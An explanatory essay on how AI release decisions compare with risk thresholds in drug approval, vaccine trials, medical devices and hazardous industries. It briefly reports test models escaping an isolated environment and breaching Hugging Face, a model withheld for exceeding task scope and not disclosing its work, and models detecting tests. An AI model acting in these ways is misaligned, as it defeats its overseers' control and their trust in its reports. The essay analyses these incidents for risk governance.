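# When an AI system is safe enough to release, and whether passing evaluations shows it

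## What deciding to release an AI system involves

Releasing an AI system means making it available to people outside the team that built it, such as colleagues elsewhere in the company, a few chosen customers, or the public. Some of them may use it to do harm, and the system may also cause harm that nobody intended, so someone has to judge beforehand whether the danger is small enough to accept. For the most capable systems, developers rely heavily on tests of what the system can do to make that judgement.

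Two OpenAI decisions in September 2026 show that tests of dangerous abilities may not determine whether a model is released. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September although the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. At the end of the month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standard for staying within the scope of a task and for telling users what work it had done, according to a company statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reassuring results on tests of dangerous abilities would not have secured that model's release, since OpenAI did not hold it back over its abilities.

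### Risk, and what is left of it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) Some management standards include possible gains as well as losses in "risk". The paper leaves gains out of the risk estimate and includes them later, in the decision about how much risk to accept.

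Suppose a town is about to open a public swimming pool. The most important harm is drowning, which is as severe as a harm can be but unlikely in a well-run pool. Safeguards such as lifeguards, a fence around the deep end and a rule about unaccompanied children lower the risk while still letting the town have a pool. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is called the residual risk. The town council has to consider the residual risk, rather than the risk without safeguards, because nobody is proposing to open the pool without lifeguards.

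Marginal risk is the risk that something adds to a stated baseline. Suppose a town opens a swimming pool. If the town's children would otherwise spend the summer at home, every drowning in the pool counts as added risk. If they would otherwise swim in the river, the pool may well save lives, which would make its marginal risk negative. The pool is the same in both cases, so a claim about marginal risk means very little without a stated baseline.

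The choice of baseline for AI is unsettled. Koessler and colleagues say it could be a world without current AI systems, a world that includes them, or a world that includes only those of rival companies. They are wary of letting a company include the systems it expects its rivals to release, because its own model would then add little risk by comparison. Every company could reason the same way, and all of them could end up acting recklessly because they expect the others to. Koessler and colleagues also want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

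Calling a risk "acceptable" leaves out who accepted it and by what criterion. A council that opens a swimming pool accepts the risk on behalf of swimmers, most of whom it never asked. Its criterion might be a limit on expected deaths, the use of the best available safety equipment, or the consent of the people at risk, and a pool could meet one of these criteria but fail another.

### Who can use the system, and whether the developer can take it back

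*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places access to AI models on a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps to itself to ones that anyone may download without restriction.

The most closed form of release is internal deployment, meaning use inside the company before or without any public release. Events in 2026 gave little reason to treat it as a safe default for models whose safety is in doubt. CBS News reported that over the summer two models OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, gained access to the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* observed that such incidents have come largely from companies' own evaluation work, not from customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named two routes to severe cyber harm, people misusing a model and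 a model taking unauthorised actions of its own accord, and acknowledged that unauthorised actions are a danger inside the company as well as outside. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which, if true, means the models were more dangerous during internal testing than they would have been after public release.

OpenAI now requires a check of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers and users intend) before staff may use it. The bar for public release still seems higher. In a statement quoted by ITPro, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the company wants development to be safe everywhere, but that "when we ship it to users" the bar is "extremely high".

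A release to selected customers gives more people access, but the developer still chooses who they are. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations, and OpenAI at first reserved GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Public access through a hosted service opens the model to more or less anyone with an account. Users only send requests to the model, which still runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and close accounts. If the model turns out to be hazardous, the developer can also patch it or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this option with the position of anyone who has published a model for download.

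Publishing a model for download means releasing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot monitor what people do with the copies or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses, recall them. A developer can supply filters and monitoring tools along with the weights, but users can easily switch them off, and people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The residual risk from determined users of an open-weight release is therefore probably close to the risk of the same model with no safeguards.

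Publishing a model's weights has benefits, such as allowing independent safety research on models near the frontier, and the marginal risk may be small. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on questions about hands-on biological know-how and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that other leading open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. gpt-oss-120b therefore added little risk beyond what those models already posed, though it may have added a good deal compared with a situation in which no such models were available for download, which can no longer be restored.

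Even the release of a hosted system is only partly reversible. Shutting down the service stops further use, but it doesn't undo a network break-in or remove instructions that somebody has already copied. Holding a model back is much easier to undo, although it causes delay and loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. For example, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Wrongly releasing a model is therefore harder to correct than wrongly holding one back, and the difference grows with the openness of the release.

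### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

A threshold is a limit set in advance, with a rule for what happens when a system crosses it. AI thresholds are based on three different quantities, and their names don't always make clear which one is meant. For instance, OpenAI's 2023 policy used the term "risk thresholds" for what were actually levels of ability.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A model above that line may count as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before there is a model to test. But it is only an indirect indicator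 of harm. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but there can be exceptions to both. Koessler and colleagues therefore want compute thresholds used only as a first filter to pick out models worth a closer look, and never as grounds for allowing a release.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, requires stronger safeguards but doesn't ban release, so GPT-6 Astra could cross it and still be released. Ability is a better guide to danger than compute and much easier to evaluate than risk, so Koessler and her co-authors would make it the main trigger for extra safety measures. But ability is only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model, how competent they are, and how well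 society has prepared.

A risk threshold states the limit in terms of the harm itself. A company might stipulate that the likelihood of cybercriminals using its system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. In principle, everyone wants this kind of limit because it refers directly to what people care about. In practice, estimates of the risk are poor because there have been few incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know their models and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers.

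Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold indirectly, to help set a capability threshold. A company or regulator first states how much risk is too much. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and identifies the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test against it. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies did not appear to have set clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies based their capability thresholds mostly on whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave less attention to how likely that harm was. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that leading companies still relied on capability thresholds to decide whether a risk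 was acceptable.

### From a test score to a decision

Conventional risk management follows a fairly fixed order. An organisation estimates the risk and compares the estimate with criteria it chose beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again until the risk is acceptable, and only then may it release the product. AI developers' reasoning often starts earlier, with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The reasoning then has to go from the test score to the model's ability, then to the risk in the world, whether that risk is acceptable, and finally the decision to release.

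A developer might give a model a hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses, the kind a biologist asks when an experiment has gone wrong, and find that it answers forty correctly. Barring clerical error, that score is beyond dispute. It describes how one model answered one set of questions when they were asked in one way.

Evaluators infer a model's ability from its score, which can be too high or too low. When GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on an existing test of writing software exploits, OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on the test material (known as contamination), and built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. A score may be too low because the evaluators did not find the instructions that produce the model's best work (the effort to find them is known as elicitation), or because the model behaved differently under test. The *International AI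 Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

A model's ability to help make a weapon creates risk only if somebody wants to make one, can obtain the materials, do the physical work and escape notice, and the model makes a difference to whether they succeed. It remains difficult to say how far material barriers still hold people back from making biological weapons. A model's inclinations matter too, since a model that tends to exceed its instructions can cause harm without a malicious user. This sort of worry stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and a test of what a model *can* do will not detect such a tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

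Suppose, optimistically, that the developer knows releasing the model would raise the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. Further experiments cannot settle whether that increase is acceptable. The answer depends on how to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as faster medical research, how much money and delay are justified to reduce the risk further, and how cautious to be when all of these figures are uncertain. A model also poses many risks at once, in cybersecurity, biology, fraud and other areas. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to combine these risks, and no agreement on whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

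An acceptable risk permits a company to release a system but doesn't oblige it to, so deciding to release is a further step. The company also has to consider legal liability, its reputation and whether a competitor is about to release something similar. It has to choose the form of release too, and that choice changes the risk.

Claims about the score, the ability and the risk are empirical, so evidence could show that they are wrong, even if the facts are hard to establish. Acceptability and the decision are value judgements, though they depend on the facts. Values also affect what gets measured, since choosing to test for virology and not for, say, the erosion of trust in elections reflects a view about which harms count. The distinction still bears on who should make the final decision. A virologist is well placed to judge whether forty correct answers amount to useful help for an amateur,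 but has no special standing on how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and her co-authors think that regulators are the most legitimate people to set that limit. They also want it set before the results come in, because a company with a finished model has strong incentives to find its risks acceptable.

In these evaluations, a pass is a result that evaluators take to show that a model is below a capability threshold. On its own, a pass is evidence only about the second link, the model's ability. It can support a decision to release the model if the people who set the threshold had already worked out what risk that level of ability brings and had good grounds for accepting it. If they based the threshold on a rough sense of which abilities sound alarming, a pass doesn't help establish what the risk is or whether it is acceptable.

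## How medicine decides that a drug or device may be sold

How much risk a medical product may carry depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what other treatments exist. Regulators can approve a chemotherapy drug that makes most patients ill and kills a few of them, because people with advanced cancer will probably die without treatment. They may reject a headache pill with a much smaller chance of damaging the liver, since someone with a headache can take paracetamol instead.

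In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a new drug only if the drug is safe and effective for the use on its label. Every drug can have adverse effects, so under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. Calling a drug safe therefore requires saying who will take it and what for.

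### Weighing benefit against risk

FDA reviewers look at how serious the condition is, which treatments are already available, how much good the new drug does, and how much harm it does once doctors have taken precautions. They record the evidence and uncertainties on each point, then write an overall judgement. The FDA describes the method as qualitative, and reviewers don't use a formula to turn these entries into a score.

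The FDA tolerates more risk when patients have no other treatment, and less when they have several safer ones. It is also stricter with preventive medicines, since the people who take them may be healthy. For a serious disease with few treatments, it may also accept more uncertainty about a drug's benefits or risks, though the company must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works. The same rate of harm in the same number of patients could therefore be acceptable for one drug but not for another.

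A company can sometimes win approval for a risky drug by lowering the dose or restricting the label to patients for whom the benefits outweigh the risks. A drug that relieves symptoms has an advantage here, because patients soon notice whether it works and can stop taking it if it doesn't. The FDA can also require warnings on the label or a formal programme to manage the drug's risks. The agency therefore approves a drug for use at a particular dose, in particular patients and with particular precautions. Doctors may still legally prescribe an approved drug for purposes not on the label.

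If the FDA expects a drug to do more harm than good across the intended patients, and nobody can tell in advance which of them would benefit, it will refuse approval even if some patients want the drug and accept the risk. The agency also considers risks to people other than patients. Its assessment of opioid painkillers, for example, includes misuse, addiction and accidental overdose among others who may get hold of them. This wider concern is probably the part of drug regulation most relevant to releasing an AI system, because many of the people an AI system puts at risk will never use it.

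Government agencies decide how much risk from a drug is acceptable, and drug companies have to show that their products are safe enough. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, found that this arrangement is common across pharmaceuticals, nuclear energy, food and aviation. AI developers, by contrast, mostly govern themselves.

### From the first volunteers to the market

Researchers test a drug on people long before anyone knows whether it is safe enough to sell. After laboratory and animal tests, and once a research-ethics board has approved the trial and the regulator has raised no objection, they give the drug to consenting volunteers. In phase 1, they usually test it on a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find a dose that people can tolerate. In phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they test it on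 hundreds or thousands of patients, usually by randomly assigning each patient to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment.

Comparing a drug with a placebo matters because people fall ill for many reasons. If 3% of patients taking a drug develop a rash, the drug may be to blame, or 3% of such patients may get rashes anyway. The placebo group shows how often the rash occurs without the drug.

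If the results are good enough, the company applies for a licence. After approval, the FDA can require further studies, and doctors and companies continue to report suspected side effects. More people take the drug at each stage, and the company or the regulator can stop the process at any of them.

Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take such a drug before approval, including those who take it only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year. Under the guideline, companies may need more patients if the benefit is small, if only some patients will benefit, or if animal studies or similar drugs suggest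 that harms may appear late. They may need fewer if the disease is rare.

### What the absence of harm in a trial can show

Suppose that a drug causes some serious harm in a proportion *p* of the people who take it, and that one person's outcome has no bearing on another's. Each person has a 1 − *p* chance of escaping the harm, so the chance that all *n* people in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a trial without a single case would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such luck less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

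(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of *n* people suffers a harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They give the rule for groups of more than 30 patients.

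With 100 patients, the bound is 3%, the figure ICH gives for its 100 patients treated for a year. With 1,500 patients, it is 1 in 500. If a million people went on to take the drug, a harm at that rate would affect 2,000 of them, even though the trials might have produced no cases. A harm that affects 1 person in 5,000 has about a three in four chance of not appearing among 1,500 people. ICH acknowledges this limitation and does not expect trials before approval to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. For harms that take many months to develop, the 1,500 figure overstates the number of relevant patients, because most of them will have stopped taking the drug by then.

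The bound also assumes that future patients will resemble the people in the trial and that the researchers would have noticed the harm. The FDA warns that patients who use the product after approval may be at higher risk than those in the trial, and that their doctors may monitor them less closely.

The same arithmetic works for tests of an AI system, although it is harder to ensure that the tests resemble actual use. If a model gave no harmful answers to 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use, then by the rule its rate of harmful answers to such requests would be no more than about 3 in 1,000. That limit would not apply to someone who spends a week searching for a request that gets a harmful answer.

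### RotaShield and its successors

In the late 1990s, rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, killed about 20 young children a year in the United States and an estimated 600,000 worldwide. The figures are from *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA licensed the first vaccine against the virus, RotaShield, in August 1998.

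In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The rate among vaccinated infants was more than twice as high, but with only six cases the difference was not statistically significant. The figures covered several candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and a federal advisory committee recommended watching for it.

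By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants to the national surveillance system. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur within a week of a dose by chance. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and early data from Minnesota and from a large health organisation in California also suggested a higher risk, though neither study was big enough to establish it.

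CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. It expected more data within months, and the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. The manufacturer stopped distributing the vaccine at about the same time, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*.

Larger investigations then found that the risk of intussusception rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Because the condition is rare, the increase came to one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. At that rate, only about one extra case would be expected among the 7,000 infants who had RotaShield in trials, too few to distinguish from chance. The five cases in the trials were a less clear warning than they may seem in hindsight. All five followed a second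 or third dose, according to CDC, whereas the risk turned out to be highest after the first.

The decision to stop recommending RotaShield was a judgement about children in the United States. The American advisers believed that oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus there, so the vaccine offered less benefit. In a country where the virus killed many children, the vaccine might well have been worth using despite one or two bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants.

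Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not have the same problem. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck employees, describes how the company designed the trial. An independent board reviewed each confirmed case of intussusception as it arose, and could recommend stopping the trial if vaccinated infants had significantly more cases than infants given a placebo. At the end, the company would calculate the relative risk, which is the rate of intussusception among vaccinated infants divided by the rate in the placebo group. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval could be no higher than 10. An FDA advisory committee unanimously approved these criteria before the trial began.

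An upper limit of 10 is stricter than it sounds. Merck expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless, and so few cases produce a wide interval. With eight cases, the vaccine would meet the limit only if no more than four were in vaccinated infants. In the company's simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing, and one that raised the risk sixfold would almost certainly have stopped the trial early. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have crossed a stopping boundary 85% to 91% of the time.

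Data from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the final criterion, so the company enrolled 10,000 more, as the plan allowed. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports a final count of 34,035 infants in the vaccine group and 34,003 in the placebo group. Heyse and colleagues report that the risk of intussusception was similar in both groups. The trial of a rival vaccine, Rotarix, was almost as large, with 63,225 infants, according to *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006).

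Both vaccines passed, and both later turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in several high- and middle-income countries, although studies in Africa found no significant increase. The trials could not have detected a risk that small. By the rule of three, even zero cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 11,000. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because the benefits still exceeded the risk. Although the trials missed this harm, they had shown what the authorities needed to know, that any such harm was small enough to accept.

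### A numerical limit for diabetes drugs

Regulators sometimes set a numerical limit on acceptable risk for a whole class of drugs. Companies used to win approval for diabetes drugs mainly by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar. In 2007 an analysis of past trials suggested that one of these drugs, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of heart attacks. This was especially worrying because people with diabetes are already prone to heart disease. In December 2008 the FDA responded with guidance that limited how much extra heart risk a new diabetes drug could carry.

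The limit applied to the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but generally had to run another trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3. These limits did not mean that the FDA accepted an 80% or 30% increase in heart attacks. Because they applied to the upper end of the interval, the company had to run a trial large enough to rule out a higher ratio, and even a harmless drug would fail if the trial was too small.

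How large a trial has to be depends on the number of heart attacks and other events in it. With two groups of equal size and *E* events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√*E*. For a drug that makes no difference to heart risk, a company that wants a 90% chance of getting the upper end below a limit *R* needs about

*E* = (2 × (1.96 + 1.28) / ln *R*)²

where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 1.28 from the 90% chance of success. This works out at about 120 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for a limit of 1.3. The two stages let patients have a promising drug while the company collected roughly five times as much evidence.

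In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement. The large trials that companies had run under the old guidance had not found that the new drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and some of the drugs lowered it. The proposed replacement dropped the fixed limits and asked for broader safety data, including data from more older patients and more patients with kidney disease. The limits may still have been useful, because without them companies might never have run the trials that revealed the benefits. But the limits were narrow and did not cover heart failure. A large trial of one drug, saxagliptin, comfortably met the limit and still found more hospital admissions for heart failure.

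### How device makers judge the risk that remains

Ziosi and colleagues give ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices, as their example of risk management for a particular class of products. Under the standard, the manufacturer decides what level of risk is acceptable and must set the criteria in advance.

The manufacturer of a pump that delivers morphine to hospital patients, for example, begins by writing down what the pump is for and what risk is acceptable, perhaps by setting the highest acceptable likelihood for harms of each severity. It then lists the ways the pump could hurt someone, including foreseeable misuse, such as a tired nurse typing 50 instead of 5. For each one, it estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm and compares them with the criteria.

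If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must try to reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways to do so. The best option is to change the design so that the pump cannot deliver a lethal dose. If that isn't possible, the manufacturer can add a protective measure such as an alarm. Warnings and training come last, since they work only if people follow them. The manufacturer must also check that these changes haven't created new risks, such as an alarm that goes off so often that nurses learn to ignore it.

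Some risk usually remains. If it still exceeds the criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may go ahead only if the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer then weighs all the remaining risks together against the device's benefits, and keeps collecting information once hospitals are using the device.

A company that sets its own criteria might set lenient ones, so it matters a good deal whether regulators scrutinise them. The standard requires somebody to judge a pump's total risk, though it gives no method for adding up the individual risks. A developer could check that an AI model meets separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and so on without ever judging the model's total risk.

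### AI medical devices

Hospitals already use a lot of AI that has gone through device regulation. By the middle of 2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, many of them programs that help doctors read scans. Most reached the market because the manufacturer showed that the product was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This is a judgement of marginal risk, with an existing device as the baseline. Its known weakness is that risk can add up over a long series of devices if each is slightly riskier than the last.

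Software also changes more easily than a pill. Suppose a company sells a program that checks brain scans for signs of bleeding, and wants to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The retrained program might do better on the new images but worse on the old ones, so the original tests would no longer show that it is safe. Sending every update back to the FDA would protect patients from bad updates but delay good ones.

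The FDA lets the manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the brain-scan program, the company might commit to testing each new version on a fixed set of scans from both types of scanner, and to releasing it only if it finds at least as many bleeds as before. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours, would generally need one.

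Even an unchanged program can perform worse if the hospital buys different scanners or starts treating different patients. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 therefore covers the whole life of an AI device, including how the manufacturer will monitor its performance in use.

This approach depends on the device having a stated purpose. A company can test a brain-scan program on brain scans, count the bleeds it misses and compare the result with how well doctors do without it. People may use a general-purpose model to do homework or to write a computer virus. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the people who manage the risks of such models must look beyond their intended uses. They say that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that most organisations do not list the possible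 misuses systematically. A developer that wanted to follow medicine's example would have to start with that list, because it can weigh benefits against risks only for a particular use and a particular group of people.

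## How product safety and hazardous industries set acceptable risk

Most products go on sale without a government agency approving them first. A company that makes ladders or toasters decides whether they are safe enough, and regulators usually step in only if people get hurt or an inspector finds a fault. The law therefore has to define in general terms how much risk is too much.

### Consumer products

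In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 allows a federal commission to set a mandatory standard for a product if the standard is reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury". The Act doesn't define the phrase. In *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a 1977 case about bicycles, a federal appeals court treated it as a balance between the severity of the injury, weighted by its likelihood, and the harm the rule would do to manufacturers and consumers, for example by raising prices or making the product less useful.

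In the late 1970s the commission estimated that the blades of power mowers injured about 77,000 people a year. It required the blade of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle. Mowers became more expensive but still cut grass. Kitchen knives also injure many people, but making them too dull to cut skin would make them useless for preparing food. A large risk can therefore be reasonable if any way of reducing it would make the product useless.

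Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, companies may sell only safe products. A safe product is one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use and consistent with a high level of protection. Companies have to consider who will use the product, especially children and older people, and whether the product's behaviour may change as it learns. A product doesn't count as dangerous merely because a safer one is available.

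Writers of international technical standards follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, last revised in 2014. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. By this definition, a product can become unsafe without changing, as happened with cars without seat belts, which were ordinary in 1950.

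Guide 51 also says designers should plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier didn't intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should be able to hold someone standing on it. This idea fits hasty or careless use better than malicious use. Someone will predictably hit another person with a chair, but few people would expect the manufacturer to prevent that.

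### Limits on the chance of death

Where a single failure can kill many people, regulators often replace words such as "unreasonable" with a number. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit applies separately to each failure of this kind, such as the loss of all flight controls. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, a failure exactly at the limit would occur somewhere in the fleet about once every 33 years.

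British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The nuclear and aviation limits use different units, which can make the nuclear limits look much laxer by comparison. If an airliner had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which falls between the two nuclear limits.

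How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A regulator who split the risk into 30 categories and allowed 30 in a million for each would have permitted ten times as much risk in total.

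The limits described so far mostly concern individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies. Regulators often set a separate limit on societal risk, the chance that one event kills a group of people. A chemical plant beside a farmhouse and another beside a city could each give every neighbour a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, but only the plant beside the city could kill thousands of people in one accident. US nuclear regulators apply their individual limit to people within a mile of a plant and their societal limit to the population within 50 miles.

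In its guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) observes that society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one person each. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review of railway safety spending, quotes this guidance.

Regulators agree much more about individual risk than about societal risk. Many use the same individual limit, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. But a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, cited by Koessler and colleagues, found that the acceptable likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The looser figure came from British limits on transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one from Swiss limits on fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limits treated even 1 in a billion as unacceptable, although Britain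 accepted a likelihood a thousand times higher.

Some of this gap may come from differences in scope, since a limit on a whole activity should be looser than a limit on one site. But the acceptable levels differ by a factor of 100,000, which is probably too much for scope alone to explain. Even for physical hazards that engineers have studied for decades, there is no standard for how unlikely a disaster must be.

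### As low as reasonably practicable

Once a company has met a limit, the limit gives it no reason to make its product safer. British law deals with this by requiring companies to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The coal board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if the burden somewhat outweighs the benefit. The owner has to prove the disproportion.

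Companies usually don't need to do a calculation, because HSE expects them to follow established good practice. A calculation is more useful when a plant is unusual or its industry has no settled practice.

Suppose that 1,000 people live near a chemical works, and a better valve would cut each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 a year for 20 years. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

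1,000 × 1/100,000 × 20 = 0.2

If five such works each fitted the valve, they would together expect to prevent one death. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values each death prevented at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices. The valve's benefit is therefore

0.2 × £1,336,800 = £267,360

The company then multiplies this benefit by a "disproportion factor", which sets how far the cost may exceed the benefit before it is grossly disproportionate. HSE describes rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors used, with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 2, the company would have to fit the valve if it cost less than about £535,000. With a factor of 10, the limit would be about £2.7 million. A £1 million valve would therefore be compulsory only with the factor of 10, although it would prevent the same number of deaths in both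 cases.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing proposals, explains that the value of a death prevented is the value of a small change in the risk of death, not the value of a life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay about £13 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay about £1.3 million to prevent one expected death.

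HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt 300 others less badly. Engineers put the likelihood of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 4,000 over the 25 years the plant will run. At those odds, eliminating the danger is worth only £9,283. HSE thinks a company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times the value of the benefit, so this one might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

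This result depends heavily on the estimated likelihood. If the engineers underestimated it by a factor of ten, the company should be willing to spend ten times as much. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and usually wants companies to show how their conclusions change when the inputs do. It also doesn't let a company use this kind of calculation to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

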